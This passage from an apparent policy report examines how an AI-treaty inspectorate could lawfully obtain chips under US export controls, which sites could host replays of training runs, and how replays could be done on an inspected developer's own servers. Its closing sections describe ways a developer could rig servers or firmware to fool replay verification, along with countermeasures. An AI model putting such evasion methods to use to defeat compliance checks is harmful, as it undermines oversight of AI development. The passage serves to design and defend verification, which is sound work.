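An inspectorate can accept American help with equipment and still be impartial. Once the IAEA has eligible equipment, it can send it to another country for safeguards work without a new US decision. An AI inspectorate that relied on paragraph (b) would have less control after delivery, because a US agency would have to approve the recipients and, in some cases, each new location.

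As with a license, Washington could learn of inspections in China in advance, but Beijing would have no similar way to learn of inspections in the United States, where Nvidia chips need no export authorization. The agency could reduce this imbalance by issuing one authorization for all treaty parties and inspection sites, since the listed conditions do not require a separate letter for each shipment.

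Washington could also stop supplying the inspectorate after a finding it disliked. According to the eCFR, BIS may suspend or revoke any license exception without notice to protect national security or foreign policy interests. It can order the return of a shipment already on its way.

A cluster already in place would fail gradually. If 5 percent of the remaining chips broke each year, 164 chips would take nearly five years to fall below the 128 needed for one copy of the model in the earlier example. The bigger risk is that developers would move to newer chips during that time.

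China could respond by controlling the supply of Ascend chips in the same way. Each government could then stop checks on runs that used its own country's hardware. That might deter either side from cutting off the other, but it would leave the inspectorate dependent on both.

### What GOV cannot lift

Even a valid use of GOV removes only some license requirements. A separate prohibition covers forbidden end uses and end users, and part 744 of the EAR determines whether any exception to it applies. Holland & Knight notes that the headquarters rule is in that part. Section 740.2 seems to imply that paragraph (b) can cover chips for entities headquartered in China, but an exporter would need to find the same permission in part 744 before supplying a Chinese national team. A US team, or an international body headquartered in Vienna, would not normally face this problem.

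The Entity List is also in part 744. GOV might therefore cover a server shipped to a neutral site in Shanghai but not one shipped to a data center run by Huawei, which is on the list. No exception is available if a party to the transaction is on BIS's separate Unverified List, so a listed shipping company could block the delivery.

### The text after the November rule

As of the eCFR's June 2026 edition, BIS had last amended GOV in October 2024, so neither the AI Diffusion Rule nor the January 2026 rule had changed it. The November 2026 rule may change it, because BIS lists part 740, which contains both GOV and section 740.2, among the parts that the rule amends.

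The list of permitted exceptions in section 740.2 has probably changed since July, when it included License Exception AIA ("Artificial Intelligence Authorization"). Holland & Knight says the November rule removed AIA. The firm's summary of the main changes does not mention GOV, and Morrison Foerster describes the removals as part of undoing the AI Diffusion Rule. GOV predates that rule, so its paragraph (b) has most likely survived. Before shipping, an exporter should confirm that section 740.2 still allows paragraph (b) for China and check whether BIS has extended the limit to Singapore and the other newly controlled countries.

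The table assumes that paragraph (b) is unchanged. "Usable in China" refers only to US permission. China would also have to let the chips in.

| GOV paragraph | Beneficiary | Usable for AI chips? | Usable in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | IAEA and Euratom | Only for nuclear safeguards, and not in the restricted countries | No |
| (b)(2)(ii) | US agencies, for official use or certain international programs | Yes | Probably, for a US team |
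| (b)(2)(iii)(B) | Companies supplying a US program with a foreign government or international organization | Yes, with an agreement, a written authorization and a US contract | Probably, if BIS accepts the inspectorate as a recipient |
| (b)(2)(iv) | Exporters acting on a written request from the Department of Defense or Energy | Yes, on its wording | Possibly, with the same doubt about recipients |
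| (b)(2)(vii) | Companies exporting microelectronics under a US agency contract | Chips yes, complete servers uncertain | Possibly, with the same doubt about recipients |
| (c) | Cooperating governments and NATO agencies | Possibly, subject to its exclusions | No |
| (d) | OPCW | Only for chemical weapons inspections, and not in the restricted countries | No |
| (e) | Suppliers of the International Space Station | No | No |

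## What would a new exemption for AI inspectors have to contain?

The existing US exceptions either name other organizations or leave a US agency in charge of supply, so an AI inspectorate would need an exemption of its own. Nuclear, chemical and arms-reduction treaties offer models, because their drafters had to decide who would supply the inspectors' equipment, who could examine it and where it would go afterward.

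### Equipment rules in earlier treaties

The IAEA's equipment has the broadest legal protection. The *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) bars governments from searching or confiscating the agency's property, wherever it is. It also exempts articles the agency imports or exports for official use from customs duties and from import and export restrictions. The agency can own its equipment and keep it after an inspection, but it needs the host government's agreement to sell it locally.

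An AI inspectorate would need more than this. The exemption covers articles "imported or exported by the Agency", but if Nvidia shipped the chips, Nvidia would be the exporter. That may be one reason the EAR have a separate exception for the IAEA's suppliers. The agreement also binds only countries that accept it, and they may attach reservations. Burkina Faso, according to an IAEA list, declines to apply the privileges on its territory to agency officials who are its own citizens. If China took the same position toward an AI inspectorate, a Chinese inspector would have no immunity while working in Shanghai.

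Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, member states approve a list of equipment for inspectors, and the OPCW's Technical Secretariat calibrates the equipment and keeps custody of it. An inspected country may not stop inspectors from bringing listed items to a site. It may check at the point of entry, with the inspectors present, that each item matches its description and carries the Secretariat's authentication, and it may exclude any item that fails either check. But these duties apply to the countries that inspectors visit or cross and do not oblige the country that makes the equipment to allow its export, so an AI treaty would have to add that obligation.

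The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent for rival national teams. Each side brought its own neutron detectors to check whether certain objects were nuclear. According to the US Department of State's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, the process worked as follows:

1. The inspecting side gave the host one detector of each model "for purchase or examination", and the host had 30 days to accept or reject the model.
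2. The inspecting side brought working sets to the point of entry. The host had five days to examine them and could partly take them apart, using methods that did no damage, while the owners watched.
3. The owners could then test the detectors with a small radioactive source to confirm that the examination had not harmed them.
4. Up to three sets stayed at each point of entry in the owners' tamper-proof containers.
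5. During an inspection, the host's escorts placed the detector and took the readings in front of the inspectors.
6. If a set failed although its container was intact, the owners took it home and told the host what had gone wrong.

New START, the successor treaty, kept joint custody. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the host could provide containers for the inspectors' equipment. The inspectors secured the containers with their own locks and seals, and neither side could open the store without the other present. The host could also ask inspectors to repeat an electronic counter's calculations by hand. A comparable right in an AI treaty would let China rerun a disputed segment on its own chips of the same model.

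New START also covered equipment for playing back the other side's recordings of telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* discusses supplying this equipment and spare parts for it, and training the receiving side's staff to operate and maintain it. In a replay treaty, each government could likewise commit to supplying the chips needed to reproduce its own developers' runs.

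These precedents apply only partly to AI chips. The US Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* allowed computers and disk drives at monitored sites, but the computers were personal computers. Neutron detectors had little value outside inspections. An AI accelerator is worth tens of thousands of dollars and can do the work that the treaty is meant to limit.

### Clauses for a chip exemption

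The exemption should name the inspectorate as its beneficiary and cover any company that supplies it. It should state that China's membership does not make the inspectorate Chinese under the headquarters rule. It would also have to override section 740.2's limit on AI chips and, for work at a listed developer's site, the Entity List. For Ascend chips, it would need to lift General Prohibition 10. If the treaty relied on national teams, the exemption would have to name the agency on each side.

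Permitted sites could include the inspectorate's headquarters, one permanent replay site in each country and every declared data center. Authorizing all the data centers at once would keep Washington from learning which one the inspectors planned to visit, and it would save time. Chemical inspectors must be able to reach any site within 12 hours of a point of entry, which would be impossible if each trip needed a license.

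The US Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* set extremely detailed quantity limits, allowing each inspector one pocket calculator and one roll of tamper-indicating tape. A fixed limit on inspectors' chips would soon be too low if developers' fleets grew. A cap of 1 percent of declared computing power would grow with them, from 164 chips for a 16,384-chip run to 2,000 for a fleet of 200,000. The treaty could combine the percentage with an absolute ceiling in total processing performance (TPP), so that exceeding the ceiling would need a new agreement.

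The cap should count working chips and allow a replacement only when a failed chip leaves the stock. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a 164-chip cluster would lose less than one chip a year. Even at 5 percent, it would lose about eight, so a small reserve would be enough.

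GOV requires the OPCW to keep "effective control" of its equipment, and a chip exemption should define that phrase. It could require the inspectorate to keep the chips in a locked room that nobody enters without staff from both sides, and to use cameras, seals and a log of every job the chips run. Shipments could follow the US Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 7 to the Inspection Protocol*, under which both sides sealed the cargo and examined the seals together on arrival.

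Nationals of every treaty party must be able to use the cluster and see its results, or the parties left out will not trust those results. The exemption could handle security concerns about individuals the way the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Under that convention, a country can reject a proposed inspector within 30 days without giving a reason, but once it has notice of an inspection, it cannot have a member removed from that team. The exemption should then authorize the release of technical information to accepted inspectors. GOV already covers technology for maintaining, repairing and operating the OPCW's equipment.

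Software updates need a joint procedure, because an update could change the arithmetic or add a hidden function. Both sides could approve each version, record its hash and rerun a reference segment with a known result before and after installation. The rerun resembles START's test with a radioactive source, but it should be stricter, since identical chips and software can reproduce a result exactly. It would still miss a hidden function that only certain data activated.

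The exemption would also need a procedure for adding new chip models. The START parties made separate agreements to replace their radiation detectors and to change their monitoring equipment, according to a US Department of Defense list. An AI treaty could list its chips in an annex that a joint commission updates, so that a new generation of chips does not require a new treaty.

The rules for disposing of the chips have to satisfy both governments. Washington would want the chips out of China once inspectors no longer needed them, while Beijing would not want hardware that had processed its developers' weights to leave the country. If both sides witnessed the destruction of old chips and storage drives on site, neither could reuse them. GOV accepts destruction for some equipment if it is "rendered useless beyond the possibility of restoration". At an assumed $30,000 per chip, destroying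 164 H200s would waste at most about $5 million. The treaty should also set a deadline for removing or destroying the chips if either side withdraws.

China would need to grant a matching exemption. It should:

- admit Nvidia chips, spares and software updates at the border without a separate approval for each shipment
- let Huawei and other makers sell, ship and repair Chinese chips for the inspectorate under the same kind of cap
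- let developers load their weights and data onto the cluster
- protect contractors from claims under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law when they follow the treaty's equipment rules
- let inspectors take their equipment out again, or destroy it.

The two exemptions should also end on the same terms. If Beijing had to give 90 days' notice but BIS could stop shipments overnight, China would depend more on American goodwill than the United States would on China's.

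### Legal routes and how easily they end

| Route | Who must agree | What it could provide | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual license | BIS, on the supplier's application | Named chips for named sites | BIS suspends or revokes it, or it expires |
| BIS rule | BIS, after consulting other agencies | A standing exception for all suppliers | BIS amends the rule or suspends the exception |
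| Statute | Congress and the President | An exemption that BIS must apply | Congress repeals it, or the President uses any power to suspend it that the statute grants |
| Treaty with implementing law | The treaty parties, two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress for the implementing law | Matching duties for both governments | A party withdraws, or Congress passes a conflicting law |

A license would suit a trial with a few servers, since BIS could grant one without changing any rules. It would be too narrow for permanent inspections, because each new site or chip model could require another application.

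A new paragraph in GOV would be the simplest standing arrangement, but BIS changes its rules often. It amended GOV 11 times between 2014 and 2024, according to the eCFR, and its November 2026 rule on remote access took effect three days after release. A later administration could remove the inspectorate's exemption just as quickly.

A statute would be harder to undo. It could order BIS to keep the exemption and require notice before any suspension. But Congress might demand conditions in return, and a law that listed particular chips would soon be out of date. Avellar and Grunewald describe the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, which suggests that an exemption without such checks would struggle in Congress.

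The most durable arrangement would combine three of these routes. The treaty would create duties for both sides, a statute would bind BIS to them, and a BIS rule would set out details. Even this arrangement could not keep inspections going if one government wanted to stop them. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 while the treaty was still in force.

### Diversion and the limits of location checks

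American critics would probably object first that China could take the chips and use them to train its own models. A good answer is that the quantity would be small. A cluster sized to replay 1 percent of a run would take about 100 times as long as the original cluster to do the whole run. By ChinaTalk's figures, China already has the equivalent of about 1.8 million H100s, so 164 more would add about 0.01 percent, and even 2,000 would add only about 0.1 percent.

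Missing chips would also be fairly easy to notice. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, though their ratings are judgments rather than test results. They also describe how it can fail. In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors alleged that men linked to the server maker Super Micro had shown inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers after sending the real ones to China. In a replay cluster, this trick would work only until the next replay, which would fail because dummy servers cannot compute anything.

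A harder case is someone using the real chips for other work between inspections. Avellar and Grunewald suggest estimating the computing a customer has used by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. An inspectorate could compare this estimate with its own job log. If the log left 10 percent of a 164-chip cluster's chip-hours unexplained, that would equal the full-time use of about 16 chips.

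Remote location checks are less useful here than they appear. Avellar and Grunewald describe a method in which a trusted "landmark" server sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 100 kilometers of the server. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia reportedly plans to add the technology to Blackwell chips. A network of landmark servers would cost an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

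Measuring network delay between a chip and landmark servers can show that a chip sold to Malaysia has not moved to China. But if the treaty has already put the chip in Shanghai, the concern is that someone will move it to a laboratory across the city. Ten extra kilometers of fiber would add only about 0.1 milliseconds to the round trip, and ordinary network delays could hide that. The check also requires a network connection, which a replay cluster should not have while it holds a developer's weights, and it cannot track chips during shipping or storage. The landmark servers would have to be near the site, where Chinese authorities might be able to tamper with them. Scher and Thiergart also warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

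Another method is to check the identity of a randomly chosen chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the owner deliver it within 24 to 48 hours to a nearby US embassy or consulate, where staff would do the check. China would be very unlikely to let a chip that had processed a Chinese company's weights go to a US consulate. Inspectors from both sides could instead examine it at the replay site, without any remote technology.

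### Reverse engineering and wider sales

Supplying only a few chips would not prevent reverse engineering, because one chip may be enough to study a design. A broken seal would show that someone had opened a server, but only after they had seen what was inside.

This objection is stronger for newer chips. Chinese companies have bought H200s legally, so a few more would reveal little. Smuggled Blackwell chips have also reached China. And copying a design would not solve Huawei's main problem, which is that it cannot make enough chips. But close study of a new chip might expose security flaws or a way to extract its secret key, which could also compromise American data centers and location checks in other countries.

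For a new chip, the two governments' demands conflict. China would want to take some chips apart to look for tampering, and START gave the host a comparable right, including the option to buy a sample. The United States would be unlikely to sell China a sample of Nvidia's latest chip. Inspecting the chips without damaging them might satisfy the United States, but it could miss a small change to the circuits. For an H200, the conflict mostly disappears, because the inspectorate could let China choose chips at random and destroy them in testing.

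Some American critics would also see the exemption as a step toward wider sales. Nvidia or a Chinese bank might argue that if Blackwell chips are safe at an inspection site in Shanghai, they would also be safe in a guarded commercial data center. But the exemption depends on who controls the chips, and a bank could not meet that condition. This answer is legally sound but politically weaker, because the inspectorate would need a new generation of chips every year or two, and each request would reopen the argument over what China may have. Beijing might also ask for more commercial sales in return for granting its own exemption.

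Even the best seals, cameras and location checks would only detect a seizure. If relations broke down, Chinese authorities could take over the site, and the United States could do little to recover the hardware. Washington could accept that risk for 164 H200s, since China would gain almost no computing power and no new chip design.

The risk is much greater for a chip that China has not yet obtained, and no clause would remove it. A workable exemption would therefore probably limit sites in China to chip models that the United States already sells there, and perhaps others already commonly smuggled in. The newest chips would stay outside China, so a Chinese developer would have to send its weights and data abroad to have a run on those chips replayed.

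## Could a facility in a third country hold both sides' chips?

If the newest Nvidia chips have to stay out of China, inspectors could still use them in a third country to check Chinese runs. A neutral host would keep Nvidia and Chinese machines at one site, where both treaty parties would observe as the runs were replayed. American developers would send their runs to the same site, so neither government would have to let the other's equipment into its own data centers.

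A replay there might work as follows:

1. The inspectors choose segments of a declared run, and the developer copies the checkpoints, data and code for those segments onto encrypted drives.
2. The developer's staff bring the drives to the site and unlock them.
3. The inspectors check the records against the hashes they already hold, then load them onto the cluster with the matching chips.
4. Observers from both sides watch the replay and learn whether each segment passed.
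5. The inspectors erase the cluster's storage, and the developer takes its drives home or destroys them.

General Prohibition 10 would still apply to the Chinese machines in a neutral country, because it also applies outside the United States. The main difficulty for the Nvidia machines is the remote access rule of November 2026.

### What the remote access rule covers

Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best Nvidia chips had been renting time on them in Southeast Asia, and BIS issued the rule to stop this. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule, which took effect on publication in the Federal Register on November 19, 2026.

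Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows that certain companies have, or will have, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP there. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Four features matter to an inspectorate:

- Indirect access counts. BIS includes access by a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them or provides them to it.
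- BIS adds up access across linked data centers, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one operation.
- The rule reaches chips already installed. If an operator begins serving Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license, even if the chips stay where they are.
- No license exception applies unless BIS provides one, as the National Law Review explains. License Exception GOV would therefore probably not help.

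BIS reviews applications under this section case by case, so it might grant an inspectorate a license.

The inspectorate would do best to have its own building, where a cluster with no outside network connection could hardly count as linked to another site. In a commercial data center, whether the inspectors' chips needed a license would depend on the other customers. If the operator already gave Chinese companies access to 13 million TPP under a license, the rule, read literally, would require another license for any advanced chips sent there, including 164 H100s for an inspectorate that replayed only American runs.

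### Would a replay cluster exceed the limit?

The National Law Review converted the limit into chip counts. The table compares its figures with the earlier example, in which inspectors replay 1 percent of a 16,384-chip run in the time the original took. The last two columns assume that the developer trained on the chip listed in that row.

| Chip | Number needed to exceed 12 million TPP | Aggregate TPP of 164 chips | Largest share of the run that inspectors could replay within the limit |
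|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 758 | 2.6 million | 4.6% |
| B200 | 334 | 5.9 million | 2.0% |
| B300 | 223 | 8.9 million | 1.4% |

A 1 percent replay fits within the limit in every case. A 5 percent replay of the H100 run would need 820 chips, which is slightly too many, but the inspectors could instead run five copies of the model on 640 chips and take 28 percent longer. The limit is on TPP, which measures a cluster's speed regardless of how long it is used, so an hour's access to 800 H100s would exceed the limit, while a year's access to 700 would not.

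A permanent inspectorate could not always manage with fewer chips by working more slowly, because new runs would keep arriving. To replay 1 percent of the computation done by a fleet of 200,000 H100s, it would need 2,000 chips, or about 32 million TPP. If four Chinese developers owned equal parts of that fleet, each would account for about 8 million TPP of that total. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule does not make clear whether the TPP for such customers should be added together.

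A cluster of 164 faster chips would also exceed the limit once each chip's TPP was a little over a third higher than the B300's. The Ascend machines may also count toward the limit, because BIS presumes that they are subject to the EAR. By ChinaTalk's figures, a 384-chip Huawei system would add about 4.7 million TPP, bringing the total with 164 H100s to 7.3 million.

### Is a replay "access" for the Chinese company?

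The limit matters only if replaying a run gives access "to or for" the company that trained it. BIS has not said how it would treat an inspection.

A strict official could argue that it does, because the cluster would run a Chinese company's code on that company's data and produce a new copy of its weights. BIS also includes third parties that take part in training models for Chinese companies, and a replay repeats training steps.

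A narrower reading better fits the rule's purpose. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS wants to stop companies from D:5 countries using large numbers of chips remotely to train advanced models. A replay only reproduces weights that the company already has. The inspectors choose the segments, operate the machines and receive the results for the treaty parties, not for the company.

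This argument would be strong if the developer's staff only unlocked the drives, had no account on the cluster and learned nothing except whether each segment passed. It would be weaker if they logged in to fix software errors or took the recomputed weights home. Replaying an unfinished run could also weaken it, because a mismatch might alert the developer to a faulty chip and so help it complete the training.

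Chinese officials who only watched would probably not count as users. Most law firms describe the rule as covering "companies", which would leave out a ministry. Jones Day uses the broader word "entities", but even on that reading, someone who watches a screen and reads a result does not use the computing power. That would change if officials could submit their own jobs, for instance to replay an American run. China might well ask for this, since observers otherwise have to trust the people who run the machines.

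The headquarters rule could then become the greater obstacle, because BIS also applies it when an entity from a D:5 country remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. This test has no minimum size, so a site with one server that Chinese officials used most of the time could meet it. BIS might then apply its presumption of denial instead of reviewing the case on its merits.

The inspectorate could keep Chinese use of the Nvidia cluster below half. This might happen anyway if the inspectorate replayed the same percentage of each country's runs, because American developers have far more Nvidia chips. The Ascend cluster would serve mainly Chinese runs, so BIS's permission for those machines should also cover that use.

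Nvidia would want evidence on all of this before shipping. Under the rule, BIS expects a supplier to find out how a foreign data center screens its customers and to be able to pass that information to BIS. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. An inspectorate with a duty of secrecy might be unable to say which Chinese companies' runs it was replaying. It could instead certify the maximum TPP that it would use for Chinese runs, if BIS accepted that.

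### The dispute over BIS's authority

A court might find that BIS had no power to issue part of the rule. Cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). BIS itself had taken this view, reasoning that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

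The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS may regulate, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. Opponents can argue that BIS would not have supported the bill if it already had that power. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the House will have to pass the bill again.

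BIS can reply that the rule regulates chips, since section 744.24 on its face restricts the supply of hardware for a particular use, as BIS has long done for weapons programs. This defense is strongest when a supplier ships chips knowing that a Chinese company will use them. It is weaker when a foreign operator acquired its chips lawfully and later took on a Chinese customer. The rule requires existing operators in that position to get a license by February 17, 2027, but WilmerHale points out that BIS does not say which prohibition the license would lift.

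An inspectorate in Vienna that already owned its chips could make the same argument against the rule. But a lawsuit could take years, and American suppliers would be unlikely to risk penalties in the meantime. Even if the inspectorate won, Congress could restore the restriction by passing the bill.

### Which country could be the host?

The same rule made several possible hosts less convenient, because suppliers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS reviews applications case by case and considers the strength of the country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement.

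The new requirement does not apply if the final recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An inspectorate in Singapore could therefore avoid needing a license by having an American company hold and run its chips, but China would then have to trust that company. Most license exceptions are also unavailable for these five countries, so the provision for cooperating governments in License Exception GOV might not help a Singaporean agency that hosted the cluster.

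The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has better terms. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), BIS applies a presumption of approval to shipments there that need a license, and preapproved recipients need no license. Legal 500 says these terms continue BIS's policy from July 2026, while Holland & Knight calls the license requirement new. Either way, the 12 million TPP limit applies in the UAE.

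The table compares four kinds of host. The last two columns are estimates because no treaty exists. Ascend machines would need BIS's permission in every country listed, so the last column covers only practical and political difficulties.

| Host | US license for Nvidia chips | Likely Chinese acceptance | Could Ascend machines come in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria or Switzerland | Probably none, if Chinese access stays within the limit | Fairly good, since China already works with the IAEA in Vienna | Probably, though Huawei might have to send engineers from China |
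| Singapore or Malaysia | Yes, with case-by-case review, unless the recipient is American | Good, since Chinese labs have trained models in Malaysia | Probably, since Huawei has explored sales in Malaysia |
| UAE | Yes, with a presumption of approval, or none for approved entities | Uncertain, because the host relies on US goodwill for its own chips | Doubtful, since the host might fear losing its favorable terms |
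| Hong Kong | Yes, with case-by-case review for H200-class chips shipped from the United States and a presumption of denial for newer ones | Very good, but the United States would probably object | Yes, more easily than elsewhere |

Austria and Switzerland look most practical, because the inspectorate could buy and replace Nvidia chips there without waiting for BIS approval. Hong Kong would be a poor choice for the newest chips, which are the main reason to use a site outside mainland China. Malaysia's experience with Chinese developers might reassure Beijing, but BIS lists the country because it sees a high risk of diversion there. Washington might therefore want a site in Malaysia guarded more strictly than one in Vienna.

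### Sending a secret run abroad

Even with a license for the chips, the developer has to let its most valuable files leave the country. The amount of data would be manageable. If a model has 1 trillion weights and each takes 12 bytes, including the training algorithm's internal state, one checkpoint is 12 terabytes. Replaying 100 separate segments could require 200 checkpoints, or 2.4 petabytes, which would fit on 80 drives of 30 terabytes each. The training data would need additional space.

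Matching hardware could halve the number of checkpoints the developer has to bring. If the replay reproduces the original exactly, the inspectors can hash the resulting weights and compare that hash with the one they already hold, so they need only the checkpoint at the start of each segment. If the replay is only approximate, they also need the checkpoint at the end to measure how far the replayed weights are from the recorded ones.

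The theft of even one checkpoint could be serious. A checkpoint from late in a run is nearly as useful as the finished model, and the code and data would reveal how the developer trained it. Letting a developer keep the last tenth of each run at home would protect the late checkpoints, but the developer could then do forbidden training in that part without fear of a replay. A better compromise would be to bring the late checkpoints to the site last, after it had handled less valuable ones safely.

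Several precautions would lower the risk. The developer's staff could travel with the drives and keep the encryption keys separate. The site could stay off outside networks, and both sides could watch the inspectors erase or destroy every drive that had held the weights. But Chinese developers would still have to load their models onto American-designed chips, while American developers would use hardware they already trusted. The risk would be more evenly shared when inspectors replayed runs on the Ascend cluster, because the host and the American observers would have the same fears about hidden functions in Huawei's chips.

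Moving the files could also require permission from the developer's own government. China's Data Security Law and related rules require an official review before data classed as "important" leaves the mainland, and some training data could qualify. BIS's repeal of its control on model weights makes the move easier for American developers, but a later administration could restore it. In Austria, European privacy law might apply to personal information in the training data unless the host agreement exempted the inspectorate.

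### Pressure on the host and later changes

A host country would want to protect its relations with both Washington and Beijing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. The department's possible responses include import restrictions and additions to the Entity List. If Washington claimed that Chinese developers were misusing the replay site, the host might close it to protect its trade. Beijing could also press the host, or tell Huawei to stop servicing the Ascend machines.

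The host's laws could expose confidential information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Power records could show when the inspectors were busy. A host agreement could exempt the site from such disclosures and protect its equipment and drives from seizure, as the IAEA's agreement protects the agency's property. It should also guarantee that developers could recover their drives if the site closed.

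The United States could change the terms without the host's consent. Greenberg Traurig notes that the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's National Security Advisor. Austria could therefore lose its license-free status after the inspectorate had moved in. BIS could also write to an individual supplier to require a license for particular shipments.

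Buying spare chips early would protect the inspectorate from a new licensing requirement for Austria, but not necessarily from a lower limit on Chinese access, because BIS applies that limit to installed chips. If BIS halved the limit to 6 million TPP, 164 B300s would exceed it, though 164 H100s would not.

BIS is accepting comments on the interim rule until January 2027, so supporters of inspection can ask for an exclusion. The rule already has one for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users, if the data center provides computing only for that purpose and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A similar exclusion could cover clusters that inspectors use only to replay declared runs. It would settle whether replay counts as access under section 744.24, but chips for a site in Singapore or Malaysia would still need a license unless an American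 recipient held them.

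## Could inspectors use chips the inspected state already owns?

A developer that has trained a model usually still has the chips it used. If inspectors replayed the training run on some of those chips in the developer's data center, nobody would have to ship chips across a border. American inspectors in China would use Chinese machines, and vice versa.

The servers would also already have the chips, network and libraries needed to match the run, even if it used H20s or H800s, which an inspectorate elsewhere might struggle to find. The developer's secrets would stay in its building. Scher and Thiergart warn that replay requires access to code that governments may one day guard as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

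The drawback is that the inspected state could rig the machines to return the answer inspectors expect, because it controls the chips, the firmware and the building.

### A replay in the developer's data center

The earlier example of a 16,384-chip run would involve 2,048 servers with eight chips each, and one copy of the model would fill 16 of them. An inspection might go as follows:

1. Before the inspection, the developer gives the inspectors a list of its servers and the hashes of its training records.
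2. The inspectors arrive at short notice and draw 20 servers at random: 16 for the replay, two as spares and two to take apart. Drawing whole racks would preserve more of the original cabling.
3. Both sides disconnect the servers from outside networks, seal them and watch them with their own cameras.
4. The developer wipes the servers' memory, and the inspectors check that nothing remains.
5. The inspectors name a segment. The developer loads the starting checkpoint, data and code, and both sides check them against the hashes.
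6. The servers replay the segment. Each side uses its own small device to hash the resulting weights and compare them with the record.
7. The inspectors leave with one agreed result, pass or fail. The developer wipes the servers again and puts them back to work.

The 20 servers are about 1 percent of the fleet. The developer would lose them for more than five days if the segment had taken an hour in the original run.

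Inspectors can check the wipe by giving the developer random data to fill all the memory, then asking for pieces of it back. A server that had secretly kept something else would not have room for all the random data. *Memory Wipes*, a report by the hardware engineering firm Amodo on its first experiments with H200s, estimates that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mainly because disks are slow to write. Without the disks, the estimate is about 43 minutes for each compute tray, so inspectors could save most of a day by replacing the disks instead of wiping them.

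The small devices in step 6 need only ordinary processors, which fall far below the 3A090 thresholds. An exporter would still have to check other control-list entries.

### How a rigged machine could pass

Suppose a developer trained partly on forbidden data and gave the inspectors a false record that listed permitted data instead. A server that followed this record would produce weights that differ from the developer's, so the segment would fail the check. A rigged server could make the segment pass by ignoring the permitted data and training on the forbidden data again.

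The server would only have to store the forbidden data, which is much smaller than the answer. If each training step used 16 million tokens at 4 bytes each, the data for a 100-step segment would be 6.4 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. A developer with 100 false segments would have to store the data for all of them, or 640 gigabytes, because it could not predict which one the inspectors would pick. A wipe would remove this data from any memory the inspectors knew about, but not from a hidden chip.

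The inspectors can at least prevent the simplest trick, in which the server returns the recorded hash without doing the work. They would withhold the recorded hash from the server and hash the server's output on their own device. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends a similar setup, in which powerful but untrusted machines do the heavy computing and each side checks the result on its own minimal device.

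### Random selection

Random selection works well if the host has rigged only some of its servers. In the 16-server layout, the first server reads the training text and the last compares the model's predictions with that text. The host would have to rig both to swap in the forbidden data. If the inspectors assigned the roles at random, the chance that both were rigged would be about 1 percent with a tenth of the fleet rigged and 25 percent with half. Repeating the segment on newly drawn servers would reduce the chance that both were rigged each time to about 0.01 percent and 6 percent.

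But a firmware update can change every server in a fleet at once. The servers' results would then match no matter which ones the inspectors compared.

A fleet-wide change would probably involve many engineers, and one of them might reveal it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include whistleblower programs and staff interviews among six largely independent ways to check compliance. They note that how well whistleblower programs work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

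### Test computations with known answers

Inspectors could look for altered firmware by giving the servers a job whose answer they already know. An American team could train a small model on its own H100s at home, then repeat the job on H100s in Shanghai. With the same software and layout, the weights should match bit for bit, as they did when Srivastava and colleagues repeated runs on one type of chip.

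A rigged server could compute correctly during such a test and return false results only when it detected the developer's real data. To make this harder, the inspectors could replay the real segment twice, once unchanged and once with a tiny change to the starting weights. On a server that hasn't been rigged, the second result should differ slightly from the recorded checkpoint. If the first result matched exactly and the second was far off, the server had probably detected the original input. A more careful cheat could program the server to detect similar inputs too. None of the experiments described here included this double replay.

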